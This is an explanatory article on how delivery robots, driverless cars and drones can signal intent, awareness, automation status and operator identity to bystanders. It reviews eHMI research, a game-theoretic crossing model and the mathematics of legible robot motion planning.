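# Making robots, drones and autonomous vehicles legible to bystanders

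## Who bystanders are and what they need to know

Delivery robots, driverless cars, cleaning machines and drones now move through places that people use for other things, such as pavements, crossings, airport halls and the air above gardens. Most people who encounter such a machine did not order it, do not run it and know little about it. Legibility is how easily they can tell what the machine is, who is responsible for it and what it will do next.

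Several professions have worked on legibility, or something close to it, for different purposes. Researchers in human-robot interaction study how people interpret a machine's movements and lights. Vehicle regulators decide which lamps a car may carry. Aviation authorities require drones to broadcast an identifier so that someone can trace the pilot. The law of armed conflict gives legal force to marks such as the red cross, which protect people and buildings from attack. A sign designed for one purpose can be useless for another. For example, a radio identifier that helps police find a drone's pilot doesn't help the person underneath predict where the drone will go next.

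### Bystanders, users and co-workers

A bystander is a person near a machine who neither operates it nor asked for its service, and who has had no training with it. On a road, bystanders include cyclists and other drivers as well as pedestrians. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two kinds of floor-cleaning robot for six hours at a large European airport. The airport's cleaners are the robots' co-workers. They start the robots, sweep under the benches that the robots cannot reach and sometimes go over an area again after a robot has passed. Passengers, by contrast, meet the same robot once, on the way to a gate, and have only their "ordinary competence and general expectations" to go on.

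A signal on a public street has to make sense at first sight or use a meaning that people already know from traffic, because passers-by can't be trained to read it. A warehouse, by contrast, can teach its staff that a pulsing amber lamp means a turn. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), the equipment on a vehicle's exterior that signals to people nearby. It also sets the requirement that eHMIs work for people with no prior training, often under time pressure and where a misreading can have serious consequences.

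Bystanders also have no say in whether robots operate around them. After a workshop in September 2025, MassRobotics, a robotics organisation in Boston, described systems operating among "non-consenting members of the public". Unlike a customer, who can delete a delivery app, a pedestrian who dislikes the robot can only take another street. Any beep or flashing light that the robot adds affects people who gain nothing from the delivery.

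A signal that takes several seconds to understand will miss most of the people it is for, because many never look at the robot and those who do usually keep walking. In the field study *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), most passers-by who noticed a robot turned their heads to stare at it without slowing down. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024), Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti recorded about twelve hours of video around delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, and found that people rarely paid the robots any attention.

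Researchers disagree over the word "bystander". The workshop paper *The Forgotten in HRI* (human-robot interaction, 2020) proposed "incidentally copresent persons" for people who do not seek out a robot but find themselves near one. Pelikan and colleagues object that such encounters are incidental only from the designer's point of view, and they also warn against using "bystander" too rigidly. In one of their recordings, a window cleaner saw a robot coming, stopped work and cleared a gap. The robot seemed to slow down where a walker would have hurried through, and the cleaner said "hurry up" and gave it a little kick. The cleaner had not asked for the robot but was not a passer-by either, because the robot had come through the cleaner's workplace. *Beyond the User* (Dobrosovestnova, Babel and Pelikan, 2025) maps the positions besides user that people can take around a public robot. The objection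 is fair, but "bystander" can stay as long as it describes a person's relation to one machine at one moment, since someone who collects a coffee from one robot is a bystander to the next.

### Four messages

When a person is in charge, bystanders already get much of what they need. Walkers adjust their pace and path to one another without speaking, and they avoid cutting through groups walking together. A bystander can see that a driver is in control, tell from the driver's glance that they have been noticed, and trace a name through the number plate if something goes wrong. A driverless car still brakes, and Tran and colleagues report that in early trials, which hid the driver to make the car look empty, pedestrians largely went on using its movement as they would any other car's. But without a driver, pedestrians lose eye contact and waves, which give some support for familiarity and trust.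 A drone doesn't even have a number plate that a person on the ground could read.

A machine can give bystanders four kinds of information. Intent is what the machine is about to do, such as turn, yield or start moving. Awareness is whether it has detected a particular person, and a signal that shows this is called an awareness signal. Automation status is whether the machine is currently driving or acting by itself, which can change mid-journey when a human takes over. Operator identity is the person or organisation responsible for the machine, or a number that can be used to find them.

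*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) starts from the space-sharing conflict, a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same place at the same time in the near future. To get through it, each road user has to move and perceive, so each has reason to learn the others' intent (how they plan to move) and awareness (what they have noticed). The scheme leaves out whether a vehicle is automated and who operates it, because neither determines who goes first.

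Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a transparency standard, then in draft at the engineers' association IEEE, that grades autonomous systems from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences. For bystanders, the first requirement is that an autonomous system should be hard to mistake for anything else and should identify itself as one at the start of any interaction. Bystanders would then know what kind of thing they have met, but not whose it is.

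### Implicit cues, explicit signals and two senses of legibility

An implicit cue is information that the movement itself carries, such as a car slowing or a robot leaning into a turn. An explicit signal is a light, word, sound, symbol or projection that a designer has added to communicate. Markkula and colleagues separate the two by asking whether the behaviour affects the road user's own movement or perception. Braking changes the car's movement whether or not anyone is watching, so it counts as implicit even when a driver brakes early to reassure someone. Flashing the headlights at a pedestrian changes only what the pedestrian knows, so it is explicit.

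On this definition a driver's glance is also implicit, because turning the head both lets the driver see the pedestrian and shows the pedestrian that they have been seen. An automated vehicle's sensors do not usually turn towards what they detect, so they give no such sign. The vehicle can show awareness by slowing for someone or by using an added signal. Movement reveals almost nothing about automation status or the operator's identity, so only explicit signals can convey them reliably.

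Movement conveys intent better than any other message, and pedestrians rely on it heavily. The experimental study *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) notes an apparent consensus that implicit cues dominate when people meet automated vehicles, but does not accept that this makes explicit cues gimmicks.

In the broad sense, legibility covers everything a bystander can tell about a machine, by any means. Roboticists also use a narrower, mathematically defined notion called legible motion, which is movement that lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the machine's goal. Predictable motion, by contrast, is movement that matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. For example, a robot heading for the left of two doors moves predictably if it drives straight there. If it swings left early, an onlooker who doesn't know its goal can tell sooner which door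 it is heading for.

*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's message as legible to the extent that an observer interprets it correctly, and uses "intuitive" for how easy people find it to understand without instruction. By these definitions, a flashing light that people interpret correctly only after much hesitation is legible but not very intuitive. A drone could also make its direction clear to everyone and still be illegible in the broad sense, because nobody can tell whose it is.

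### Three encounters

Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement beside a pedestrian and is about to turn left across her path. Pelikan and colleagues followed robots of this kind, which belong to Starship Technologies, a company that has run services in Britain, the United States and Estonia. The robots are knee-high, have six wheels, weigh about 35 kilograms and sometimes move faster than a person walks. The customer and the shop deal with the robot through an app, but the pedestrian can judge it only by its behaviour. Above all, she needs to know what it is about to do, early enough to shorten a step. Knowing that it has detected her is little help if she cannot tell which way it is going.

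The same recordings show this going wrong. A pedestrian was walking behind a robot when it drove over some floor markings and braked so hard that its back wheels left the ground. The pedestrian stopped short, one arm out for balance. Nothing visible on the pavement explained the robot's stop. Schreiter and colleagues tested the turning case in an experiment where a robot announced a left turn just before its path met a person's. In one version, a yellow light swept along the robot's base. In the other, a small humanoid mounted on top turned its head, pointed and said "Turning left".

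A pedestrian waiting to cross a road without traffic lights as a driverless car approaches most lacks a sign that the car has noticed her. According to the review *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the implicit information that influences pedestrians most is the car's distance and the time left before it arrives. Braking shows much of the car's intent, but not for whom it is stopping. Brown and colleagues describe a "halting problem" that an earlier study found in social media videos of self-driving cars, in which a car stops for no clear reason, appears to wait for another car, and then starts to move just as the other one does. A pedestrian who took such a stop as an invitation to cross would be in more danger than a driver who did the same.

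With a human driver, a pedestrian can look for eye contact or raise a hand. According to the 2023 review, pedestrians also do this with automated vehicles, to make sure the vehicle has seen them and to ask for the right of way. A signal that the vehicle has detected a pedestrian would only partly replace a driver's response, because the vehicle may still drive on. Markkula and colleagues give the example of a driver who has seen a pedestrian but keeps looking elsewhere to show that the car will not yield. An awareness signal is therefore useful to a pedestrian only if she also knows that the vehicle intends to stop.

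When a drone hovers over a garden, the householder wants to know whose it is, and perhaps whether it is filming, rather than who has right of way. The householder can't tell from the drone's movement, since a drone inspecting the neighbour's roof may hold still just like one recording the garden. The operator's identity matters most, because the operator can explain the purpose, take a complaint or delete the footage. Whether a pilot or software is holding the drone in place would matter little to the householder. The draft that Winfield and colleagues describe covers drones, and its higher levels for bystanders require warnings and information about the data a system collects, since a machine may well record people who never dealt with it.

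Bystanders may want to find the person in charge of other robots as well as drones. Some passers-by in *Peek into the `White-Box'* looked around after spotting the robot, as though searching for something, and often then left. They may have been looking for its owner, but observation alone cannot confirm that.

Research has covered these encounters unevenly. Of the publications that Tran and colleagues reviewed, 407 concerned passenger cars and only 28 concerned freight and goods vehicles, which include delivery robots. Much of what designers believe about signalling to people on pavements therefore comes from research on cars.

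### Who a sign is for, and how people read it

Automation status was not the first thing bystanders needed to know in any of these encounters, because the people who most need it are often not the ones about to step into the road. A police officer who sees a person reading behind a steering wheel, for example, needs to know whether the car is driving itself. Mercedes-Benz has received approval for turquoise marker lamps that show when an automated system is in control.

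A turn light or a spoken warning serves the person nearby. A number plate mainly serves the authorities, because anyone can read it but only someone with access to the register can link it to a name. A radio message may serve another machine, such as an aircraft that has to keep its distance. In war, a red cross on the roof of an ambulance is meant for enemy pilots. Winfield and colleagues divide the human audience into users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system and investigators need a record like an aircraft's flight recorder, neither of which would be useful on the outside of the machine.

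Remote ID rules require a drone to broadcast by radio an identifier, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point. Bystanders can see a lamp, a plate or a painted emblem, but they need a receiver to pick up this broadcast. A householder without one may be unable to identify a drone over the garden, even if it complies fully with the rules.

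## Deciding whether a machine should signal

Any moving machine gives bystanders some information without extra equipment. A lamp, a voice or a number on the side costs money, competes for people's attention and can be wrong, so the designer's first decision is whether to add one. Some arguments for adding one are about avoiding collisions, and others are about finding whoever is responsible after harm or letting people know they are dealing with a machine.

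### The case for signalling

When a car and a pedestrian want the same few metres of road, each has to guess what the other will do, and people guess wrong even when they can see the vehicle. *External human–machine interfaces: Gimmick or necessity?* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) reviews three arguments against added signals and five for them. It cites an analysis of 56 crashes between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists at European intersections. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for instance by assuming that the driver had seen them too. The 2012 analysis covers ordinary traffic, so it shows that a vehicle's movement can mislead people but not that a signal light would have prevented the crashes.

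An automated vehicle could also announce a stop before it begins to brake, because its software plans its speed in advance. A human driver can indicate a turn but has no good way to show whether the car is about to hold its speed or slow down. De Winter and Dodou describe a virtual-reality experiment in which people held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The car always began braking 35 metres away, and its signal changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres. People felt safe sooner with a signal than without one, and the effect was largest when the signal changed at 50 metres, before the car had slowed. On this view, a signal does more than replace the missing driver, because it gives a warning that no driver could have given.

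Game theory gives another reason for a machine to signal by more than its movement. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models a vehicle and a pedestrian who can show their intent only by their position. The best strategy for each then includes some chance of letting a collision happen. Intuitively, if one player were certain to give way, the other could always go first. Fox and colleagues suggest that other forms of signalling might lower the chance of a collision, though real pedestrians don't follow optimal strategies.

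Accountability is a reason to signal even where no signal could have prevented the harm. If a machine injures someone, breaks a fence or films a garden, the person affected needs to find somebody who can answer for it. A driver can give a name at the roadside, but a driverless machine has to carry something that can be traced to a person. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) proposes that every autonomous robot should have a legal custodian on an official register, much as cars have registered keepers. This argument only supports signalling the operator's identity. An identifying number demands little attention during the encounter because it is useful even if nobody reads it until the next day. However, it can expose the operator's privacy, which matters most to people who fly drones.

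*Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) argues that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, whether or not it has harmed anyone. It proposes a law requiring an autonomous system to be hard to mistake for anything else and to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe has the same two requirements.

The red flag in Walsh's title comes from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of any motor vehicle. Walsh concedes that the law restricted vehicles more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it. He still holds that the public has a right to advance warning until society has adjusted to a new technology. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1896, and Britain's first motoring death came the same year. By 1926 the country had one serious road injury a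 year for every 13 vehicles. Those figures don't show that the flag would have saved people, since speeds and traffic had grown as well. The right Walsh defends may be temporary, since he accepts that society might repeal such a law once autonomous systems are normal.

For cars, Walsh suggested distinctive plates, like those that learner drivers carry, or a flashing magenta light. He gave four situations in which this would help other drivers, who could expect an automated car to stop when a light changes, see through fog by radar, wait its turn at a junction, and slow down at an unexpected diversion. The first three assume that the car drives better than a person. If that is false, a driver who sees the light and follows the car closely in fog is worse off, so a label helps only as far as people's beliefs about labelled cars are accurate. The strength of the right-to-know argument is that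 it doesn't depend on such benefits. The right is also easy to satisfy in many cases, because a knee-high robot with six wheels, for example, is obviously not a person.

People can also mistake a human for a machine. When a friend asked Walsh how a self-service checkout recognised fruit, he guessed that software sorted it by colour and shape. The friend told him that a human operator was identifying it by camera. A remotely controlled delivery robot could mislead passers-by in the same way. For cars, *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) restates Walsh's proposal as a requirement that other drivers not mistake an automated vehicle for a human-driven one.

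In 2018 the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) adopted a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles, which can drive without a human ready to take over. It recommends that they communicate with other road users in a clear, effective and consistent way (UN News, 2018). Smith's *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* quotes the fuller wording, which calls for "sufficient information about their status and intention". That phrase does not mention awareness or operator identity.

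The resolution is non-binding, according to *UNECE adopted resolution on the deployment of automated vehicles in road traffic*, a notice from CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association. The word "sufficient" also lets a carmaker argue that brake lights and indicators are enough. Four years later the matter was still open. GlobalAutoRegs' *International Federation of Pedestrians*, a list of that group's submissions, includes a 2022 paper to WP.1 whose title is a question about whether automated vehicles should signal their status and intended actions.

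### Whether movement is enough

The main argument against added signals is that pedestrians already manage without them. De Winter and Dodou note that people often cannot see a driver's eyes because of darkness, glare or sunglasses, and that hand gestures and flashed headlights are rare in ordinary traffic. If drivers seldom communicate in these ways, there is little for a driverless car's signals to replace.

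*Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested how people respond to a car that seems to have no driver. The researchers hid the driver in a costume that looked like a car seat, and the car carried sensors and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". They drove it across a pavement at a car-park exit and around a traffic circle on the Stanford campus, filmed 67 people who encountered it and interviewed 30 of them. Of those interviewed, 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 thought that the car was driving itself. Yet only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of it.

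Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and then briefly set off again. Other people then slowed down or stopped, and some looked repeatedly for a driver. One person described starting to cross and stopping again when the car began to move. Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that designers might not need special lights or robotic faces for most pedestrians, and could add warnings for the few who come too close.

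The study is weaker evidence against signalling than it first appears. The car carried a large label, so these pedestrians were given information about its automation status. The person at the wheel could see them, so the car stopped more reliably than it would have with a faulty detector. The researchers filmed no ordinary car for comparison, and people on a Silicon Valley campus may be unusually relaxed about automation. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) reports that pedestrians did change their behaviour when other researchers ran a hidden-driver study with 130 participants in the Netherlands.

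Eye contact matters more than its rarity suggests, but only in a narrow range of situations. De Winter and Dodou report an observational study in a car park where pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. They also report an online experiment that varied when a driver made eye contact and when the car gave way. Eye contact had no effect when the car was too far away for participants to see it, and it did not persuade people to cross in front of a car that was driving away. It had a strong effect when the car was slowing down or waiting. The Stanford pedestrians hesitated at this point, when a stopped car began to move again.

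For most crossings, then, good braking is enough. A signal about intent or awareness can add most in the last few metres, when the car is slow enough to seem safe but may still accelerate. The objection also doesn't apply to signals that show whether a car is driving itself or who operates it, since movement can't convey either.

### Attention, confusion and over-reliance

Signals that work in a laboratory may fail on a street. De Winter and Dodou cite a trial in busy traffic where pedestrians often did not notice the light strip on the car, and another where they looked at the car no more often with a signal than without one. Critics also worry that messages from many vehicles could distract people so much that they miss something important. A brighter lamp is easier to notice but also more distracting. This is a reason to use fewer signals and to show them only when a bystander has a decision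 to make.

People's liking for signals doesn't settle whether a machine should use them. In the button experiment, 23 of 28 participants ranked the car without a signal last. Support was weaker among people who met an automated shuttle in mixed traffic, of whom 17 thought its external communication necessary, 8 helpful but not necessary, and 5 unnecessary. At an airport, 102 vehicles carried a front brake light for three and a half months, and the 197 staff questioned were moderately positive about it. But the staff were co-workers rather than bystanders, and they met the vehicles repeatedly, so they had time to learn what the light meant.

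Lack of agreement is another problem. Researchers had counted 70 designs by the middle of 2019, and de Winter and Dodou suggest that it may even be right to use none. *Road vehicles*, from the standards body ISO, has since provided design guidance on visual communication from automated vehicles, so the field is less chaotic than it was in 2022. But Tran and colleagues find that researchers still disagree about whether vehicles need explicit signals in addition to movement. They also note that virtual-reality studies tend to give clear, positive results, while studies with physical prototypes and hidden drivers give mixed ones.

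Scoring the designs doesn't resolve this either. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon (2026), in *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, drew up 223 questions and applied them to four signals and to movement alone. The scores favoured carefully designed movement together with text displays. However, one of the seven categories gives a proposal more points for communicating more kinds of information. This puts movement alone at a disadvantage, so the scores can't show whether people need the additional information.

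Over-reliance is the most serious drawback, because it can make a helpful signal dangerous. In a virtual-reality experiment that de Winter and Dodou describe, pedestrians repeatedly met automated cars with a light strip that showed when the car would stop. At the 19th encounter the strip lit up but the car kept going. Many people stepped into the road, and some walked into the virtual car's path. Something similar could happen on a real street if a car signals that it is stopping for one pedestrian but has failed to detect another who is closer.

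A designer could prevent many such errors by linking the lamp to the brakes, so that it lights only once the car is slowing. But people in the button experiment gained most from a signal that came before any braking. That is also when a false signal does the most harm, because pedestrians have no movement to check it against. A cautious designer would give up some of the early warning and build the lamp so that it stays off if it fails.

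People can also wrongly rely on a signal because other manufacturers put it on less capable machines. Smith saw cars with turquoise lamps in showrooms in a Chinese shopping mall, although those cars offered only driver assistance. If this practice spreads, a police officer who sees someone asleep in a car with a turquoise lamp will not know whether that person should be driving.

### The burden on the pedestrian

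When a car stops, a pedestrian only has to see that it has stopped. If it also signals, she has to notice the signal, understand it and work out whether it is meant for her. De Winter and Dodou list signals that failed at one of these steps. Some people mistook lights for sensors, and others could not tell whether the word "GO" was an instruction to them or a statement about the car.

After a collision, a manufacturer might argue that the lamp gave fair warning. De Winter and Dodou leave liability out of their discussion, although they can imagine manufacturers wanting signals for transparency. The red flag rule of 1865 made the vehicle's owner responsible for warning people. A lamp that pedestrians must learn to read shifts part of that burden to people who gain nothing from the journey.

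A signal should add information without requiring bystanders to notice or understand it. The vehicle has to be just as safe for a child, a blind person or someone looking at a phone as for a pedestrian who reads the lamp correctly. A designer can check this by covering the lamp and repeating the safety tests. If the car is then more likely to hit someone, its safety depends on the lamp when it should depend on the brakes. The reviews that Tran and colleagues compare also agree that a vehicle should inform people of its own behaviour rather than tell them what to do, since another car may be coming.

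### The crossing as a game

People may cross more boldly in front of a car if they know it is automated. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. On most streets pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or inattentive. An automated car is not drunk or inattentive, and it follows the law. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model gives way to a conventional car but crosses in front of a self-driving one.

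In a simplified version, let b be what the pedestrian gains by crossing first, L what she loses if the car hits her, and p the chance that the car does not yield. Waiting is worth 0. Crossing is worth b with probability 1 − p and −L with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p)b − pL. Crossing is better than waiting when p is less than b/(b + L).

If b = 1 and L = 1000, which are illustrative values, the threshold is 1/1001, or about 0.001. If the pedestrian thinks a human driver fails to yield with probability 0.002, crossing is worth 0.998 − 2, or about −1, and she waits. If she learns that the car is automated and puts that probability at 0.0002, crossing is worth 0.9998 − 0.2, or about 0.8, and she crosses. The street, the car's speed and her hurry are the same in both cases.

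Without a label, the pedestrian has to judge each car by the average. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that Millard-Ball's result assumes that people can recognise an automated vehicle. Suppose half of the cars are automated and she cannot tell which. The average p, the chance that a car won't yield, is then 0.0011, just above the threshold, so she waits for every car. If the share rises to 60%, the average falls to 0.00092, and she steps out in front of every car, including the human-driven ones, which are ten times as likely not to yield. A label would let her take priority over automated cars before they became that common, and keep her from stepping in front of human-driven ones.

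The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Braking distance.** Millard-Ball's pedestrians can cross safely only where speeds and sight lines leave the car room to stop. A label can't shorten that distance, and p rises steeply as the car gets closer.
- **What people believe.** The pedestrian acts on the p in her head. One person in the Stanford study thought that crossing had been riskier than it seemed because nobody was behind the wheel, but added that the car would make no human errors. A label may raise p for some people and lower it for others.
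- **Other traffic.** The game has one car and one pedestrian, without a second lane or a human driver close behind the car that brakes.
- **Habit, courtesy and law.** Many people wait because they were brought up to, or because stepping out is illegal.
- **Responses.** Manufacturers can make cars more assertive, and cities can rebuild streets. Millard-Ball mentions fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalkers as ways of keeping traffic moving, with more streets designed for walking as the alternative.

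Millard-Ball had not tested the prediction himself when the university reported it. He said he wanted to step in front of a self-driving car but always noticed the cars a bit too late.

If pedestrians do become bolder, that is not necessarily abuse. A person who claims priority at a marked crossing is using a right that fast traffic had made too dangerous to use. Passengers lose time and pedestrians gain it, which a city may reasonably prefer. But because their passengers lose time, manufacturers have a motive to keep their cars unmarked, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them alone.

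### Obstruction and attacks

Other behaviour is plainly hostile. Tran and colleagues mention field studies of people honking at automated cars and of "griefing", which means deliberately provoking or hindering a vehicle. They also describe a General Motors patent for a car that would first respond to hostile pedestrians with lights and sounds, and could then change its route or notify the authorities. An automated car that stops for anyone in its path is easy to trap, and a passenger may be unable to drive it away.

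In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned a Waymo driverless taxi, and in June 2025 people set several more on fire during protests in Los Angeles over immigration raids. The attackers did not need a status lamp to identify the cars, which carry large sensors and Waymo's name. Walsh noted in 2015 that rooftop sensors gave automated cars away, and expected the cars to become harder to recognise as the equipment shrank. A lamp therefore adds little risk for a car that is already conspicuous, but could add more for one that looks like any other.

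A label can also make people more patient with a machine. Rothenbücher and colleagues saw only one person who seemed upset when their car crept forward, and that person said a human driver would have annoyed them more. Others took photographs. But pedestrians' reactions to a novelty on a campus in 2015 are a poor guide to how people behave in a city where driverless taxis have become a political symbol. Arson during a protest is also a poor guide to how people treat these vehicles on an ordinary day. To learn whether labels provoke abuse, someone would have to run marked and unmarked versions of the same vehicle on the same streets and count the incidents.

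Until then, the risk of abuse is a reason to choose a label's form carefully rather than to disguise the machine. A small lamp or plate can satisfy the public's right to know without displaying a company's name in large letters. Operators who expect trouble can also prepare for it, for example by having staff respond quickly when someone blocks a vehicle.

### Which messages a machine owes

A designer can settle most cases by asking a question about each message, then checking what happens when the message fails.

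| Message | Question to ask | When the machine owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Could a bystander want the same space, and would movement alone show in time what the machine will do? | They could, and movement would not |
| Awareness | Does the bystander's next step depend on having been detected? | It does, and the machine can tell reliably whom it has detected and will act on it |
| Automation status | Could someone take it for a machine under human control, or would knowing change what they should do? | Either is true |
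| Operator identity | Could the machine hurt, obstruct or record someone who would then need to find the person responsible? | It could, which covers almost every machine in a public place |

For all four, the designer should ask what would happen to someone who misses the message or believes it when it is false. If that person would be injured, the designer has to make the machine's behaviour safe first and add the signal afterwards.

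A delivery robot that turns across a pedestrian's path should show her its intent and give her a way to find its operator. Its shape already shows that nobody is on board, but not whether someone is steering it remotely. A driverless car at a crossing can show most of its intent by braking early. It needs an additional signal only when it is slow or stationary and may set off again, and a status signal if it looks like an ordinary car or has a person in the driver's seat. A drone over a garden should let the householder identify its operator, and once it starts to descend with a parcel into the space where she is standing, it should also show her its intent.

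## Making movement easy to read

A delivery robot can show which way it will go before it turns, provided its software takes onlookers into account when planning the path. Most planning software is designed only to find an efficient path to the goal that avoids collisions. Onlookers often can't tell where such a path leads until late, because the first few metres towards one doorway look much like the first few metres towards the next.

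### Two inferences in opposite directions

In 2013 the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished legible motion, which reveals its goal early, from predictable motion, which follows the path people expect. Their field had tended to treat the two as the same. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, attributes the difference to whether the observer infers the goal from the movement, as with legible motion, or the movement from the goal, as with predictable motion.

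The two properties conflict when several goals are plausible, because the expected path to one may be nearly as good a path to another. When there is only one door ahead, the straight path is both expected and clear, which helps explain why engineers assumed that a robot moving as people expect would also make its intentions clear.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference between predictable and legible motion to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, which is predictable, but write a note more carefully when someone else has to read it.

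### Guessing a goal from half a path

To plan legible motion, the software needs a model of how an onlooker guesses the robot's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa start from a finding in psychology that people, including infants, expect others to act efficiently, and expect the same of robots. The derivation has four steps, in which S is the robot's starting point, Q is its current position and G is a possible goal.

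1. Give every path a cost C, such as its length, that stands for how inefficient it looks. The onlooker expects cheap paths most but doesn't rule out dearer ones, so the probability of a path is proportional to exp(−C), which shrinks quickly as the cost grows.
2. Suppose that the goal is G. The chance of seeing the path so far is the total probability of all the paths from S to G that begin that way, divided by the total probability of all the paths from S to G.
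3. These totals run over infinitely many paths, so approximate each one by its cheapest member. If V(Q,G) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, the chance becomes exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q,G)) divided by exp(−V(S,G)).
4. Use Bayes' rule to turn the chance of the path given the goal into the chance of the goal given the path. Multiply by P(G), which is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and scale the results so that they add up to 1 across all the goals.

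The result is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V(S,G) − C(path so far) − V(Q,G)) × P(G)

The exponent measures how much effort the robot would have wasted by coming this way if its goal were G. C(path so far) + V(Q,G) is the cost of the whole trip if the robot now takes the lowest-cost path to G, and V(S,G) is the cost of going there directly from the start. G is more probable when less effort would have been wasted.

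Suppose a robot starts at (0,0) and is going to a goal at R = (1,3), while another possible goal is at L = (−1,3). The cost is the length of the path, and an onlooker initially thinks both goals are equally likely. Each goal is √10, or 3.16, from the start. Halfway along the straight path to R, the robot is at (0.5,1.5) and has covered 1.58. R is another 1.58 away, so a trip to R would involve no extra distance. L is 2.12 away, so a trip to L would total 3.70, which is 0.54 longer than the direct path. The exponentials are exp(0) = 1 for R and exp(−0.54) = 0.58 for L, so P(R) is 1/(1 + 0.58), or about 0.63.

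If the robot instead bends its path through (1, 1.5), it has travelled 1.80 when it reaches that point. R is then 1.50 away and L is 2.50 away, so the waste is 0.14 for R and 1.14 for L. The exponentials are 0.87 and 0.32, and P(R) is 0.87/1.19, or about 0.73. The onlooker is clearly surer at the halfway point than with the straight path, and the whole bent path is 3.30 long, only 4.4% longer.

The length of the path so far appears in the sum for every goal, so it cancels out and only the robot's present position affects the probabilities. The modelled onlooker therefore assigns the goals the same probabilities whether the robot reached (1,1.5) by a long loop or drove there directly.

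A legible path makes the onlooker sure early, so the score for a whole path gives more weight to its beginning:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration, so that the weight falls steadily to zero. A rough score for the example averages P(R) at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the movement, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. On the straight path, P(R) is 0.55, 0.63 and 0.75, for a score of 0.61. If the bent path reaches its corner at half time, P(R) is 0.60, 0.73 and 0.80, for a score of 0.68. Most of the gain comes in the first half, when a person walking nearby can still use the information.

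### How far to exaggerate

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, turned the legibility score into a planning method. The software starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. The resulting path bulges away from the wrong goal. Animators have long exaggerated characters' movements to make them easier to read, but nobody had programmed the robot to exaggerate.

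Without a limit, the software keeps exaggerating the detour. In the worked example, a detour through (2,1.5) raises P(R) at that point to 0.83 and makes the path 36% longer than the straight one. Going out to (3,1.5) raises P(R) only to 0.85 and makes the path 85% longer. The probability still rises because the onlooker in the model considers only two goals, so a robot far to the right seems less likely to be going left. A real person might also think the robot is broken or going somewhere else entirely.

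Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a limit, β, on the cost of the path, and let the software improve legibility only within it. They call the paths within this limit a trust region, because the model can be trusted only while the robot still moves more or less as people expect. To find out where the region ends, they made seven videos of a dot moving to one of two goals. One showed the most predictable path, and the other six showed paths with β doubling from 10 to 320. In these tests the cost was the sum of squared velocities instead of length. Each of 297 online participants watched one video and stopped it when they recognised the goal.

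Legibility rose with β up to 40 and then levelled off. The expected fall at higher values was not significant, perhaps because most people who saw the most exaggerated path answered at the very start, before they saw its middle. A follow-up with 90 people showed everyone the first half of a path and asked them to guess the goal and rate their confidence. Confidence was higher at β = 40 than at 320, and people at 320 were more inclined to think that the robot was going to neither goal. The evidence that too high a β makes a path less legible therefore comes from a follow-up added after the main experiment had not shown the effect. The follow-up also used a dot on a screen, so the figure of 40 can't be carried over to a six-wheeled robot on a pavement.

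In an earlier test by Dragan and Srinivasa, 432 people judged videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. On a scale that combined speed with correctness, where random answers would score 2.5, people scored 6.75 when the path was the more legible one and 5.73 when it was the more predictable one. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect was small. For her thesis, Dragan had people work alongside a robot on a shared physical task. Legible motion led to smoother teamwork than predictable motion, but this improvement was smaller than the one from using predictable motion instead of motion planned only to reach the goal without collisions.

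Exaggerating a robot's path can even make its goal harder to guess. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles, both normally and while making their choice as clear as they could to someone opposite. When trying to be clear, people took longer (750 milliseconds against 650) and opened the hand earlier, but seldom swung the arm wide. The researchers then showed 30 people a simulated robot arm. Changing the duration of its reach or its type of grip made their guesses faster and more accurate, while exaggerating its path made them worse.

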